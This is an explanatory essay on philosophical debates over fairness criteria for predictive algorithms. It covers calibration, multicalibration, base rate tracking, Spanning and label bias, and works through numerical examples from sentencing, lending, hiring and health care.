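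A court could also favour a group by ignoring information about its members. Suppose half of the white defendants have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk. A tool that cannot tell them apart gives them all a score of 40%, and a court with a threshold of 50% releases them all. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Corbett-Davies, Goel and three colleagues, concludes that scores and outcomes alone are not enough to show whether someone designed a tool in this way. The paper found no evidence that any organisation had done so on purpose. So although Flores and colleagues found that black and white defendants with the same COMPAS scores had similar arrest rates, this does not show that the tool used the evidence about both groups equally well.

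Calibrated scores can harm people without anyone intending it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced designers may leave out important predictors. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues imagine a lender that expects little profit from a poor community, so it concentrates on studying everyone else and gives each member of the community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated, but the members who would repay cannot get a loan.

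Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, so none of this refutes him. Corbett-Davies and Goel go a little further and regard calibration as largely incidental. They think a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. Scores made this way will usually be calibrated.

### Emily's score

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, denies that calibration gives scores the same meaning across groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the same score may correspond to a different frequency of the predicted outcome in each. Philosophers call the question of which frequency applies to a particular person the *reference class problem*. It goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth.

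In her example, a tool gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The shares who turn out positive are as follows:

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and for each combination of the two, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if she is judged as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if she is judged as a woman, and 70% if she is judged as a 20-year-old white woman.

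The table also shows a problem with calibration by race itself. Among 35-year-old women with a score of 8, 80% of the black women turn out positive, compared with 60% of the white women. A judge who knew a defendant's age and sex would therefore have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on race, which calibration was supposed to prevent.

One more fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change her figure again, so 70% isn't necessarily the right one, even though it takes account of everything in the table. A standard proposal, which goes back to Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that includes all the relevant information and nothing else. Alan Hájek doubts that any such rule will work, and argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability.

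Hu also argues that to know calibration by race gives everyone's score the same meaning, we would have to know that race is the right reference class for every person the tool scores, which is very unlikely. And if we had a general method for finding the right class, we could look up each person's probability directly and would not need calibration for reassurance. She thinks philosophers have overlooked this partly because in their examples we know almost nothing about people except the group they belong to, which is a room in Hedden's example and a section of students in Long's.

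A defender of calibration might instead argue that what matters is how groups compare. Women's scores as a whole should mean the same as men's, or a randomly chosen woman and man with the same score should have the same expected risk. Hu answers that tools score individuals, so there are no "woman scores" beyond the scores of particular women, and the average woman is a statistical fiction. The claim about groups can be true, but it is "cold comfort" to someone whose own score is misleading.

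Hedden instead asks whether a tool is unfair to individuals *because of* their membership in a group. Hu replies that Hedden still takes for granted that the group in question, such as a race, determines what a person's score means. Hu also argues that statistics cannot show which of a person's groups explains a mistaken score. If a black woman of 35 gets a score that is too high, we cannot tell from the numbers whether this happened because she is black, because she is a woman, or for some other reason. Sometimes we do know the reason, but from facts about the tool and the society rather than from the rates. For example, a tool may use race explicitly, or it may work badly for a small minority because it learned its patterns from the majority.

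The second answer seems right, but calibration still has a use. If a tool's scores are consistently too high for black defendants, the explanation may well involve race. Hu accepts that people who use calibration to help them look for other kinds of unfairness can ignore her argument. This is close to Fleisher's view that the statistical criteria are evidence. Hu makes the same objection to other criteria, including base rate tracking, which Benjamin Eva has proposed instead of calibration.

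### Black women at General Motors

Hu also worries, on ethical grounds, that people who judge what is fair to a group by its average member tend to overlook its worst-off members. This is a central concern of *intersectionality* theory, which studies people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality", illustrated it with the case of *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. The company hired no black women before 1964, and all the black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it later laid off workers by seniority. Five black women sued. The court would not let them sue as black women, only as black people or as women, and it found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964.

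An auditor who tests a tool for race and then for sex could make the same mistake. Stewart gives an example with seven people. One of them, a white man, scores 0 and is negative. The other six all score 2/3:

| People with a score of 2/3 | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 1 of 2 positive | 1 of 1 positive | 2 of 3 positive |
| White | 1 of 1 positive | 1 of 2 positive | 2 of 3 positive |
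| All | 2 of 3 positive | 2 of 3 positive | 4 of 6 positive |

The scores are perfectly calibrated by race and by sex. But the only black woman is positive, so her score is too low. The score underrates her if a positive is someone qualified for a job, but the mistake is in her favour if a positive is someone who will reoffend.

Equalized odds has the same weakness. In another of Stewart's examples, each combination of race and sex contains one positive and one negative. The tool scores the black men and white women perfectly and gives everyone else 0.5. The average score of actual negatives is then 0.25 for men, for women, for black people and for white people, but it is 0.5 for black women and 0 for white women. The average scores of actual positives fall short of 1 by the same amounts.

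An auditor can avoid this by testing the combined groups directly. Stewart proves that a score calibrated for black women, black men, white women and white men is also calibrated by race and by sex, and that the same holds for equalized odds. But it is hard to know how finely to divide people. A tool calibrated for every possible group would also be calibrated for each group of one person. The share of positives in such a group is either 0 or 1, so each person's score would have to equal their outcome, and the tool would have to predict perfectly.

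Calibration within every possible group remains very demanding even with a margin of error. If scores may differ from the true frequency by up to five percentage points in any group, every actual positive must score at least 95% and every actual negative at most 5%. Equalized odds for every possible group is also very demanding, because all actual positives must receive one score and all actual negatives one score. A tool can do that only by separating positives from negatives perfectly or giving everybody the same score.

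It may be impossible to calibrate an imperfect score for even two groupings at once. Stewart describes a population of three people, a black man and a black woman who are positive and a white man who is negative, for which no imperfect score is calibrated by both race and sex. A court might therefore be able to meet the requirement for one year's defendants but not for the next year's, and it would not know whether it could until it learned the outcomes.

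### Calibration for every group one can find

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed *multicalibration* as a compromise between testing a few large groups and testing all possible ones. One first chooses a collection of groups, C, which may overlap. Write p\* for a person's probability of being positive given all the information available to the tool. The scores are multicalibrated with respect to C, with a tolerance of α, if for every group S in C and every score v:

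| v − (average p\* of the people in S who score v) | ≤ α

The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some scores will go to too few people to give a reliable average.

C might contain every sufficiently large group that a fairly simple computation can identify, such as all those defined by a combination of four attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain this restriction with a weather forecast made a year ahead. The forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days, and it rains on eight. The forecast was badly wrong about the two dry days, but nobody could have identified them in advance, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

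Their learning procedure looks for a group in C whose scores are too high or too low, corrects those scores, and repeats this until no error exceeds the tolerance. It can also correct an existing tool's scores, leaving them at least as accurate as before. This is an advantage over equalized odds, which often reduces accuracy. The procedure also needs little data, since the number of past cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

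If C included groups defined by income as well as area, multicalibration would expose the bank that scored by neighbourhood, because southerners with a steady income have a score of 0.30 but only 10% of them default. Multicalibration would also correct Emily's score if C included combinations of race, age and sex.

Hu grants that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but she does not think it solves her problem, because any tool that makes errors will be miscalibrated for some groups, and one of those groups may be the right reference class for somebody. This is strictly correct, but the guarantee may still be good enough for a judge. If C includes every group that the judge can distinguish, then nothing the judge knows about two defendants with the same score gives a substantial reason to read their scores differently. Their true risks may still differ, but it is hard to see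 what more the judge could do about that.

### One job and 260 names

Calibration may also be unnecessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that we do not demand it in ordinary hiring and have no good reason to demand it of algorithms. He gives an example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, another version of the argument. A thousand people apply for a job. Because past sexism kept women from getting the necessary experience, far more of the men are qualified. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex, and it correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

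| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Actually qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified by the committee | 194 | 66 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 84% | 27% |

Social scientists test for hiring bias with audit studies, sending employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. Such a study would find no bias in this committee, even though the committee's verdict of "qualified" is much less reliable for women than for men. Lippert-Rasmussen infers that three claims cannot all be true: that miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. He is confident that the claims are inconsistent and, more tentatively, gives up the one about sentencing.

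Hedden could accept much of this. The committee only sorts people into two classes, so in his terms it violates predictive parity, which he already rejects. Among the people the committee judges qualified, a calibrated score would be 0.84 for men and 0.27 for women. Everyone else would score below 0.06. Applying a single threshold of 0.2 to these scores would produce the same verdicts as the committee's.

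The conflict appears when the employer chooses from the 260 names. If it draws one at random, there is about a one in four chance that a woman will get the job. If it ranks the candidates by calibrated score, a man will certainly get it. Most people would call that sex discrimination, and Lippert-Rasmussen sees no fairness-based reason to favour the men on the list. He adds that if the committee gave male applicants a few extra points, but not enough to achieve calibration, a defender of calibration would have to say that the scores were still unfair to men. Hedden could reply that the scores are fair and only the employer's use of them is unfair. That reply is consistent, but it makes calibrated scores much less useful as a protection against unfair treatment.

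Most of the differences between hiring and sentencing do not seem to matter. It does not seem to matter whether a computer or a committee decides, since it would be odd to call only the computer unfair if both reached the same verdict on every applicant. It also does not seem to matter that courts belong to the state, since a state can also be an employer. The most promising difference is that courts impose harm, while employers hand out a benefit. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that one can redescribe avoiding prison as a benefit, and that our view of the hiring case would not change if the job were a bad one.

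This last answer is not very convincing. Suppose a court used the same figures to jail everyone it judged dangerous. It would jail 66 women, of whom 48 were harmless, on evidence that gave each only a 27% chance of reoffending. The women could object that this risk is far too low to justify prison, even if the court's error rates were the same for men and women. This objection is to the low threshold, and would be just as strong if there were no men to compare them with.

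Lippert-Rasmussen also turns Long's argument about Filbert against calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee rejects might complain that the women on the list are more likely to be there by mistake. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of getting onto the list by mistake would still have been 10%, so he has no reason to wish he were one. By Long's own principle, he has no complaint of procedural unfairness. The argument applies only where miscalibration results from a difference in base rates. If men and women were equally qualified, miscalibrated verdicts might well be a sign of bias. Lippert-Rasmussen does not recommend that courts equalize their error rates, since courts have other aims, such as preventing crime.

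### Acting on a score

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think that whether calibrated scores treat people fairly depends on how the scores affect their welfare. They treat unfairness as a kind of discrimination, using an earlier definition by Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, a practice discriminates against members of a socially important group if it treats them worse because they belong to that group, and either makes them worse off relative to others or comes from hostility or contempt.

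In their first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service. Each film comes with a score, which they take to be the probability that they will enjoy it. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching a film with probability p is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

and they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gains them 0.25 per film on average. The service gives women calibrated scores but gives men miscalibrated ones. Suppose that Bob's scores are all 0.2 too high. He then watches films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21. Men are worse off because of how the service treats them, so it discriminates against them.

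Equal error rates would not necessarily protect Bob. He and Ann might choose the wrong film equally often, but if he typically had a 10% chance of enjoying his bad choices and she had a 40% chance of enjoying hers, his expected loss from each mistake would be 0.8 and hers only 0.2.

Loi and Heitz's second case is a judge who decides on parole using the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The labels come from different thresholds for men and women, chosen to equalize the error rates, so they are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. The average harm to people who would not reoffend is then the false positive rate, which is the same for men and women, so neither group is worse off and the judge does not discriminate.

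That verdict depends on averaging only over people who would not reoffend. If the false positive rate is 20% in both groups and the reoffending rates are 50% and 30%, the judge wrongly detains 10 of every 100 prisoners from the first group and 14 of every 100 from the second. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that a different model of harm might lead to a different requirement. This does not undermine their more general point that miscalibration does the most damage when people rely on a score to make decisions about their own lives.

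They add that calibrated scores may still matter to the judge as a way to jail fewer harmless people and release fewer dangerous ones. A judge can apply a threshold from Long's formula, such as 67%, directly to a calibrated score. The weaker version of calibration is just as useful if the judge knows the frequency that goes with each score. Either way, the judge can expect the estimates to be right on average, at least about the outcome the label records.

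However, they will be right on average only for groups in which the score is calibrated. In Hu's example, a judge who believed that every 8 meant an 80% risk and detained people above 75% would detain all the women who scored 8, although only 67.5% of them turn out positive. Real tools can have this problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women are typically less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so scores that ignore sex can overstate women's risk and encourage harsher decisions about them. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have therefore adopted separate tools for women and men.

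## Proposed replacements for the two criteria

Since 2022, several philosophers have proposed replacements for equalized odds and calibration. They see some merit in one or the other but are satisfied with neither. Two proposals weaken calibration. The others change which people an auditor compares, or make the audit's result depend on a moral judgement or on how the groups came to differ.

### Base rate tracking

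Benjamin Eva proposed *base rate tracking* in 2022. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

average score in a − average score in b = base rate in a − base rate in b

Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, the first group's average score should be 0.2 higher. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits this into two demands, that the difference in average scores be no larger than the difference in base rates and that it be no smaller. Eva thinks both are well motivated. For example, it would be unfair to women if they reoffended much less often than men but a tool predicted similar rates for both.

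Eva's original example was a lender whose algorithm relied on zip codes. In a version with simple numbers, 20% of applicants in the north of a city default and 30% of those in the south do, regardless of race. The algorithm gives every applicant in the north a score of 0.1 and every applicant in the south a score of 0.9. The south is home to 80% of the black applicants and 20% of the white applicants.

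| | Black applicants | White applicants | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

These scores satisfy the weaker version of calibration, because people with the same score default equally often whatever their race. But they make a small difference between the groups look eight times as large, which violates base rate tracking.

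Base rate tracking would not detect much else about this lender. If the lender changed the two scores to 0.2 and 0.3, the scores would pass both tests, but the lender could still refuse everyone in the south, like the bank that scored by neighbourhood. Full calibration also implies base rate tracking, since the average of a calibrated score in any group equals the group's base rate. So the criterion is useful mainly to people who, like Fleisher, ask only for the weaker version of calibration.

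Averages can also hide mistakes within a group. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) describes two groups that each contain one positive and one negative. In the first group the positive scores 3/4 and the negative 2/3, and in the second these scores are reversed. The groups have the same base rate and average score, so base rate tracking holds, even though the tool ranks the people in the second group in the wrong order.

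In 2012 Dwork and colleagues proposed that two people's scores should differ by no more than the people themselves differ on a measure of similarity relevant to the task. Eva prefers to compare groups rather than individuals because it is unclear where this measure would come from. If a second algorithm picks out the relevant traits, we need to know whether that algorithm is fair, and several equally accurate algorithms may pick out different traits. The base rates used to compare groups are easier to establish, at least where the outcome labels are reliable.

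An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people would find it less fair to search only the riskier ones. This objection applies only to the requirement that scores differ by at least as much as the base rates do. Eva could also answer that the airport treats passengers alike without predicting that they are alike. That seems right for airports, but the distinction between treatment and prediction is harder to maintain when a score directly determines the treatment, as when a lender uses it to set each borrower's interest rate.

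Base rate tracking does not escape the conflict with equalized odds either, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved. Let x be the average score of a group's actual negatives, z the average amount by which its actual positives fall short of 1, and p its base rate. Then:

average score − p = x − p(x + z)

Equalized odds makes x and z the same in both groups. The right-hand side can then be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool is perfect (x + z = 0).

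Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios. If the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3 and the average scores are 5/6 and 1/2, the tool overrates each group by 1/6, so it satisfies the difference version. It fails the ratio version because its average scores are 1.25 times the base rate in one group and 1.5 times in the other. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that only a perfect tool could satisfy the difference version for every possible group, but a tool that gave everybody a score of 0 would satisfy the ratio version. He treats this as a modest reason to prefer differences.

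### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart assume that fairness requires equalized odds and ask how much of calibration can be kept alongside it. They propose a condition they call *Spanning*, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores that the tool gives to people in that group.

A tool violates Spanning if 25% of a group reoffend but every member has a score above 0.25. We can tell it overrates the group without looking at any other group. Equalized odds can miss this mistake, since a tool that gave everyone a score of 0.9 would satisfy that criterion.

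Calibration implies Spanning, but Spanning can hold together with equalized odds when base rates differ and the tool is imperfect. In Nielsen and Stewart's simplest example a threshold of 0.5 would sort everybody correctly, but the result does not depend on that. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Actual positives who score 0.8 | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
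| Actual negatives who score 0.8 | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Share of people scoring 0.8 who are positive | 80% | 63% |
| Share of people scoring 0.2 who are positive | 20% | 10% |

Both base rates lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so Spanning holds. Equalized odds holds too, because 80% of actual positives and 20% of actual negatives get the high score in each group. But the last two rows show that a judge who reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% risk will be right about Group A and badly wrong about Group B. Preventing such errors was the main reason for wanting calibration.

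Spanning is a very weak condition. A yes-or-no tool satisfies it if it classes at least one member of each group as positive and at least one as negative. Spanning can also rule out the better of two tools and allow the worse one. If a group's base rate is 25%, a tool that scores everyone in it just above 0.25 fails, while a tool that gives a couple of people low scores and everyone else very high ones passes. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they offer Spanning only as a necessary condition, so a tool that passes may still be unfair.

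They also consider whether a company could cheat by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1. They answer that doing this carelessly may upset the error rates, and that nobody can *guarantee* equalized odds while assigning 0s and 1s without knowing the outcomes in advance. This is true but not very reassuring, because the two conditions are weak even in combination, which is partly why they are compatible. A tool that tossed a fair coin for everyone, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0, would almost certainly satisfy Spanning in large groups and come very close to equalized odds.

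### Comparing matched people

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) keeps both kinds of test but applies them to *matched* samples, chosen so that the groups being compared have similar characteristics. According to *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, by Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, Beigang argues that the conflict between equalized odds and equal positive predictive values shrinks when auditors analyse matched data.

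For example, suppose that in both Group A and Group B, 60% of defendants with a previous conviction reoffend, compared with 20% of those without one. A court classes everyone with a previous conviction as positive, which is 75 of every 100 defendants in Group A and 25 of every 100 in Group B. To match the groups, an auditor takes 25 defendants with a conviction and 25 without from each group.

| | Group A | Group B | A, matched | B, matched |
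| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The impossibility theorems no longer apply here because matching has made the base rates equal. If people with the same record reoffended at different rates in the two groups, some of the conflict would remain.

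Matching can also reveal a double standard that the ordinary comparison hides. Suppose the court equalized the false positive rates by also jailing 40 randomly chosen people out of the 75 in Group B who have no conviction. The false positive rate would then be 60% in both groups. But among people without a conviction, the court would jail 53% of those in Group B and nobody in Group A.

It is difficult to decide what to match on. The matched sample leaves out 50 of the 75 people in Group A who have a conviction, and 20 of those 50 were harmless people whom the court wrongly classed as positive. If they have convictions only because the police patrol their streets more heavily, the auditor has removed the people with the strongest grievance. If the auditor matches on every fact that a tool uses, any tool that ignores race will give matched people the same classification, whatever the facts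 are. But if the auditor matches on too few facts, the original conflict returns.

The auditor needs to know which differences between the groups are relevant in their own right and which are part of being disadvantaged by race. The method also assumes that one can hold a person's record fixed and ask what difference race makes, but some philosophers deny that race can be separated from its correlates in this way.

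### Letting a moral judgement choose the test

The principle of Loi and colleagues, which they call *fair equality of chances*, leaves the choice of statistical test to a prior judgement about what justifies treating people unequally. It has three variables. J is whatever justifies an unequal outcome, such as need or merit; U is the benefit or harm that a person receives; and G is the person's group, where only socially salient groups count, meaning those that affect how people deal with one another across much of social life. For every value j, the principle requires:

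E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b)

In words, equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit, whichever of these groups they belong to. If the actual outcome justifies unequal treatment and the decision is the benefit or harm, this requirement becomes equalized odds. If the decision justifies unequal treatment and the outcome is the benefit or harm, it becomes predictive parity for both positive and negative classifications.

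Loi and colleagues adapt Long's grading example to show how much the choice can matter. A teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students, giving 3 an A and 300 a B, and 303 papers by Muslim students, giving 300 an A and 3 a B. In each group, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, so the grades are equally reliable. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who wrote an A paper get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslim students who did. This is plainly unfair if the quality of the paper is what justifies the grade.

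They also choose equalized odds for the programme that gives cash to likely dropouts, though they admit that this has an awkward consequence. Suppose half of the black children and 30% of the white children would leave school early, and in each group the programme helps 80% of those who would leave and 20% of those who wouldn't. Then 20% of the black children it refuses would leave, compared with about 10% of the white children it refuses. Their other case is a company that lets amateurs drive on a Formula 1 track if it predicts that they will be safe enough. Here what matters to the drivers is how the drive turns out, so approved drivers from every group should be equally likely to come through safely.

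Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may rarely support either of the standard criteria. If being jailed did 3 units of harm to a black defendant and 2 to a white one, equal expected harm to harmless defendants would require unequal false positive rates, such as 20% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

Beigang gives an example that seems to show the principle is too strong. A teacher is worse at judging young students' papers, and one religious group is younger than the other. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives a B to 30% of the A papers by young students and to 10% of those by older students. If young students wrote 80% of the A papers in one group and 20% in the other, the error rates are 26% and 14%. Matching students by age removes the gap, which suggests that religion plays no part in the errors. Loi and colleagues still count the gap as a moral concern, provided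 the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society. They would not count a gap between people born on odd and even dates as a moral concern.

This also protects the principle from Hedden's coin example, since nobody's social life depends on being in room B. But Loi and colleagues do not fully explain why social salience should matter so much. They appeal mainly to intuition, for instance about a society that convicts 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men who stand trial, and acknowledge that they offer no deeper argument.

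The principle also does not settle the dispute about COMPAS. If detention is justified by the fact that a defendant will reoffend, the principle supports ProPublica's test. If it is justified by the defendant's risk at the time of the decision, a court that detains everyone above a single, accurately measured level of risk satisfies the principle, however unequal its error rates. The two sides would then be arguing about J, which is some progress because J is a question about punishment and public safety that people can debate without statistics.

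### Performance gaps in an unjust society

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that predictions can be unjust in themselves, apart from the decisions people base on them. On their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones.

One of their examples is software that watches students during online exams and works less well for those with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the default. Suppose it correctly identifies 98% of light-skinned students and 85% of dark-skinned students, and that retraining would change these figures to 97% and 95%. Under the principle, the existing model is unjust because retraining would help dark-skinned students a lot and make the software only slightly worse for light-skinned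 students. The principle does not require equal performance, so the remaining gap of two points may be acceptable. A company could not satisfy the principle by making the software worse for light-skinned students until both figures were 85%, though that would satisfy a test of equal accuracy.

The lender that studied everyone except the members of a poor community, and gave those members the same calibrated score, also violates the principle if better data would let it tell them apart without much loss to anyone else.

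How serious a gap is depends on its cause and on who is responsible. Lazar and Stone think a gap is less unjust when it has an innocent statistical cause, such as one group having more people close to the threshold, and more unjust when the model has learned from an unjust past. A gap is also worse when a state or a large technology company endorses the model than when an individual does. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, illustrate what this implies with two societies where the same model has the same performance gap. The gap matters more in the society where the disadvantaged group suffers greater structural injustice.

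Lazar and Stone accept that Hedden's coin method is not unjust, since nothing is at stake and nobody has oppressed the people in either room. But they think the method starts to look less fair if it repeatedly determines who gets benefits and burdens, and less fair still if one room is already disadvantaged. Hedden disagrees, but Lazar and Stone think abstract cases like his leave out the features that produce the injustice.

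Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti object that the principle cannot distinguish between two tools in the same unjust society. One police force sends patrols where past crime data predict trouble. Another uses cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers to crimes the cameras have just recorded. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, and their mistakes mostly harm the people who live there. Many people find the predictions more troubling than the cameras, and would even if the police required stronger evidence from the predictions until the false positive rates were equal. Lazar and Stone could answer that they offer only a necessary condition, and that the difference lies partly in how the police act rather than in how well the tools perform.

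A more practical problem is that the principle does not specify how many points of accuracy for one group are worth one point for the other. The answer presumably depends on how unjust the society is. Applying the principle to COMPAS would also require knowing whether anyone could have built a tool that predicted better for black defendants, and how much worse off it would have left everyone else. ProPublica's tables do not contain this information.

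### Where statistics stop

Given a list of scores, outcomes and group memberships, an auditor can calculate whether a tool satisfies base rate tracking or Spanning. Auditors could still disagree about whether the outcome labels are reliable and which groups to test, as they could with equalized odds and calibration.

People using matched criteria might disagree about which traits to match on, which is largely a causal question about how race is connected to things like convictions and addresses. Fair equality of chances requires a moral judgement about what people deserve and a social judgement about which groups are salient. It does not require a causal judgement in the same way, since a gap between races can be unfair on this view even if something other than race produces it. Lazar and Stone's principle depends on history both to identify the disadvantaged groups and to explain why a model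 works less well for them. It also requires an estimate of how well a different model would have performed.

Eva resists this move away from statistics. He grants that someone might object to lending by zip code because injustice produced the connection between race, address and default. But he thinks the predictions in his example are unfair in themselves, and that statistics alone should be able to show it. The statistics do show that scores of 0.1 and 0.9 exaggerate the difference between the two areas. Once the lender corrects the scores to 0.2 and 0.3, they satisfy base rate tracking, and whether it is still unfair to refuse the southerners depends on facts about the city that are not in the lender's data.

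## What a test of one model's predictions leaves out

Most of the criteria discussed so far compare one model's predictions with the outcome labels in one set of records. An auditor who applies them takes the labels as given, looks at a single round of decisions and examines each model on its own. Each of these choices can hide a serious disadvantage, as examples from health care, lending, policing and hiring show.

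### Health costs and health needs

Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

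The tool did not use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the next. Cost was the outcome label, used as a proxy for the need for care. This choice was normal in the industry and had some basis, since sicker patients usually cost more and the programmes are partly meant to save money.

The researchers first compared the scores with costs. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps are only 3% and 4%, so the tool roughly satisfied the weaker version of calibration, applied to average costs instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

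They then compared the same scores with patients' health, using diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the 97th percentile, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Although everyone in the study had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and that discrimination by doctors and distrust of them may also reduce the care black patients receive. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A tool that predicted costs accurately was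 therefore bound to understate their needs.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real tool could not be expected to do this well, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have. Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the researchers trained a new model to predict total costs, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat less accurate at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-scoring patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5%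 for the first.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. The researchers also took their findings to the manufacturer. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with health. It says this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while the health-policy foundation NIHCM gives 84%.

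### Perfect predictions of the wrong outcome

This problem, called *label bias*, occurs when the label differs from the outcome people care about, and differs more for one group than for another. An extreme example shows why the usual tests can't detect it. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40 of every 100 people need extra care. In the first group, all 40 have high medical costs. In the second, only 20 do, because the other 20 can't get to a doctor.

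A tool that predicts high costs perfectly satisfies equalized odds, calibration, base rate tracking and Spanning. But it selects all 40 people who need care in the first group and only 20 of the 40 in the second, so its false negative rates for need are 0% and 50%. The impossibility theorems don't cover this case, because they apply only to tools that predict their label imperfectly.

Arrests can mislead in the same way when they are used as a proxy for crimes. Suppose that 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants have similar records, and that 30% of each group will commit a new crime. A heavily patrolled district, where police arrest two in three offenders, is home to 80% of the black defendants and 20% of the white ones. The rest live in a lightly patrolled district, where police arrest one in three.

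| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who commit a new crime | 30% | 30% |
| Share with a new arrest | 18% | 12% |
| Average score if the tool ignores address | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average score if the tool uses address | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A tool that ignores address gives everyone a score of 0.15. This treats equally dangerous people alike, but the tool fails a test of calibration by race because black defendants have more arrests than white defendants with the same score. If the makers add address, everyone in the heavily patrolled district gets 0.20 and everyone in the other gets 0.10. The scores are now calibrated for both races and predict arrests better. The tool passes the calibration test, but the change has made it worse at its real task, because it now rates people in one district as twice as risky as equally dangerous people in the other.

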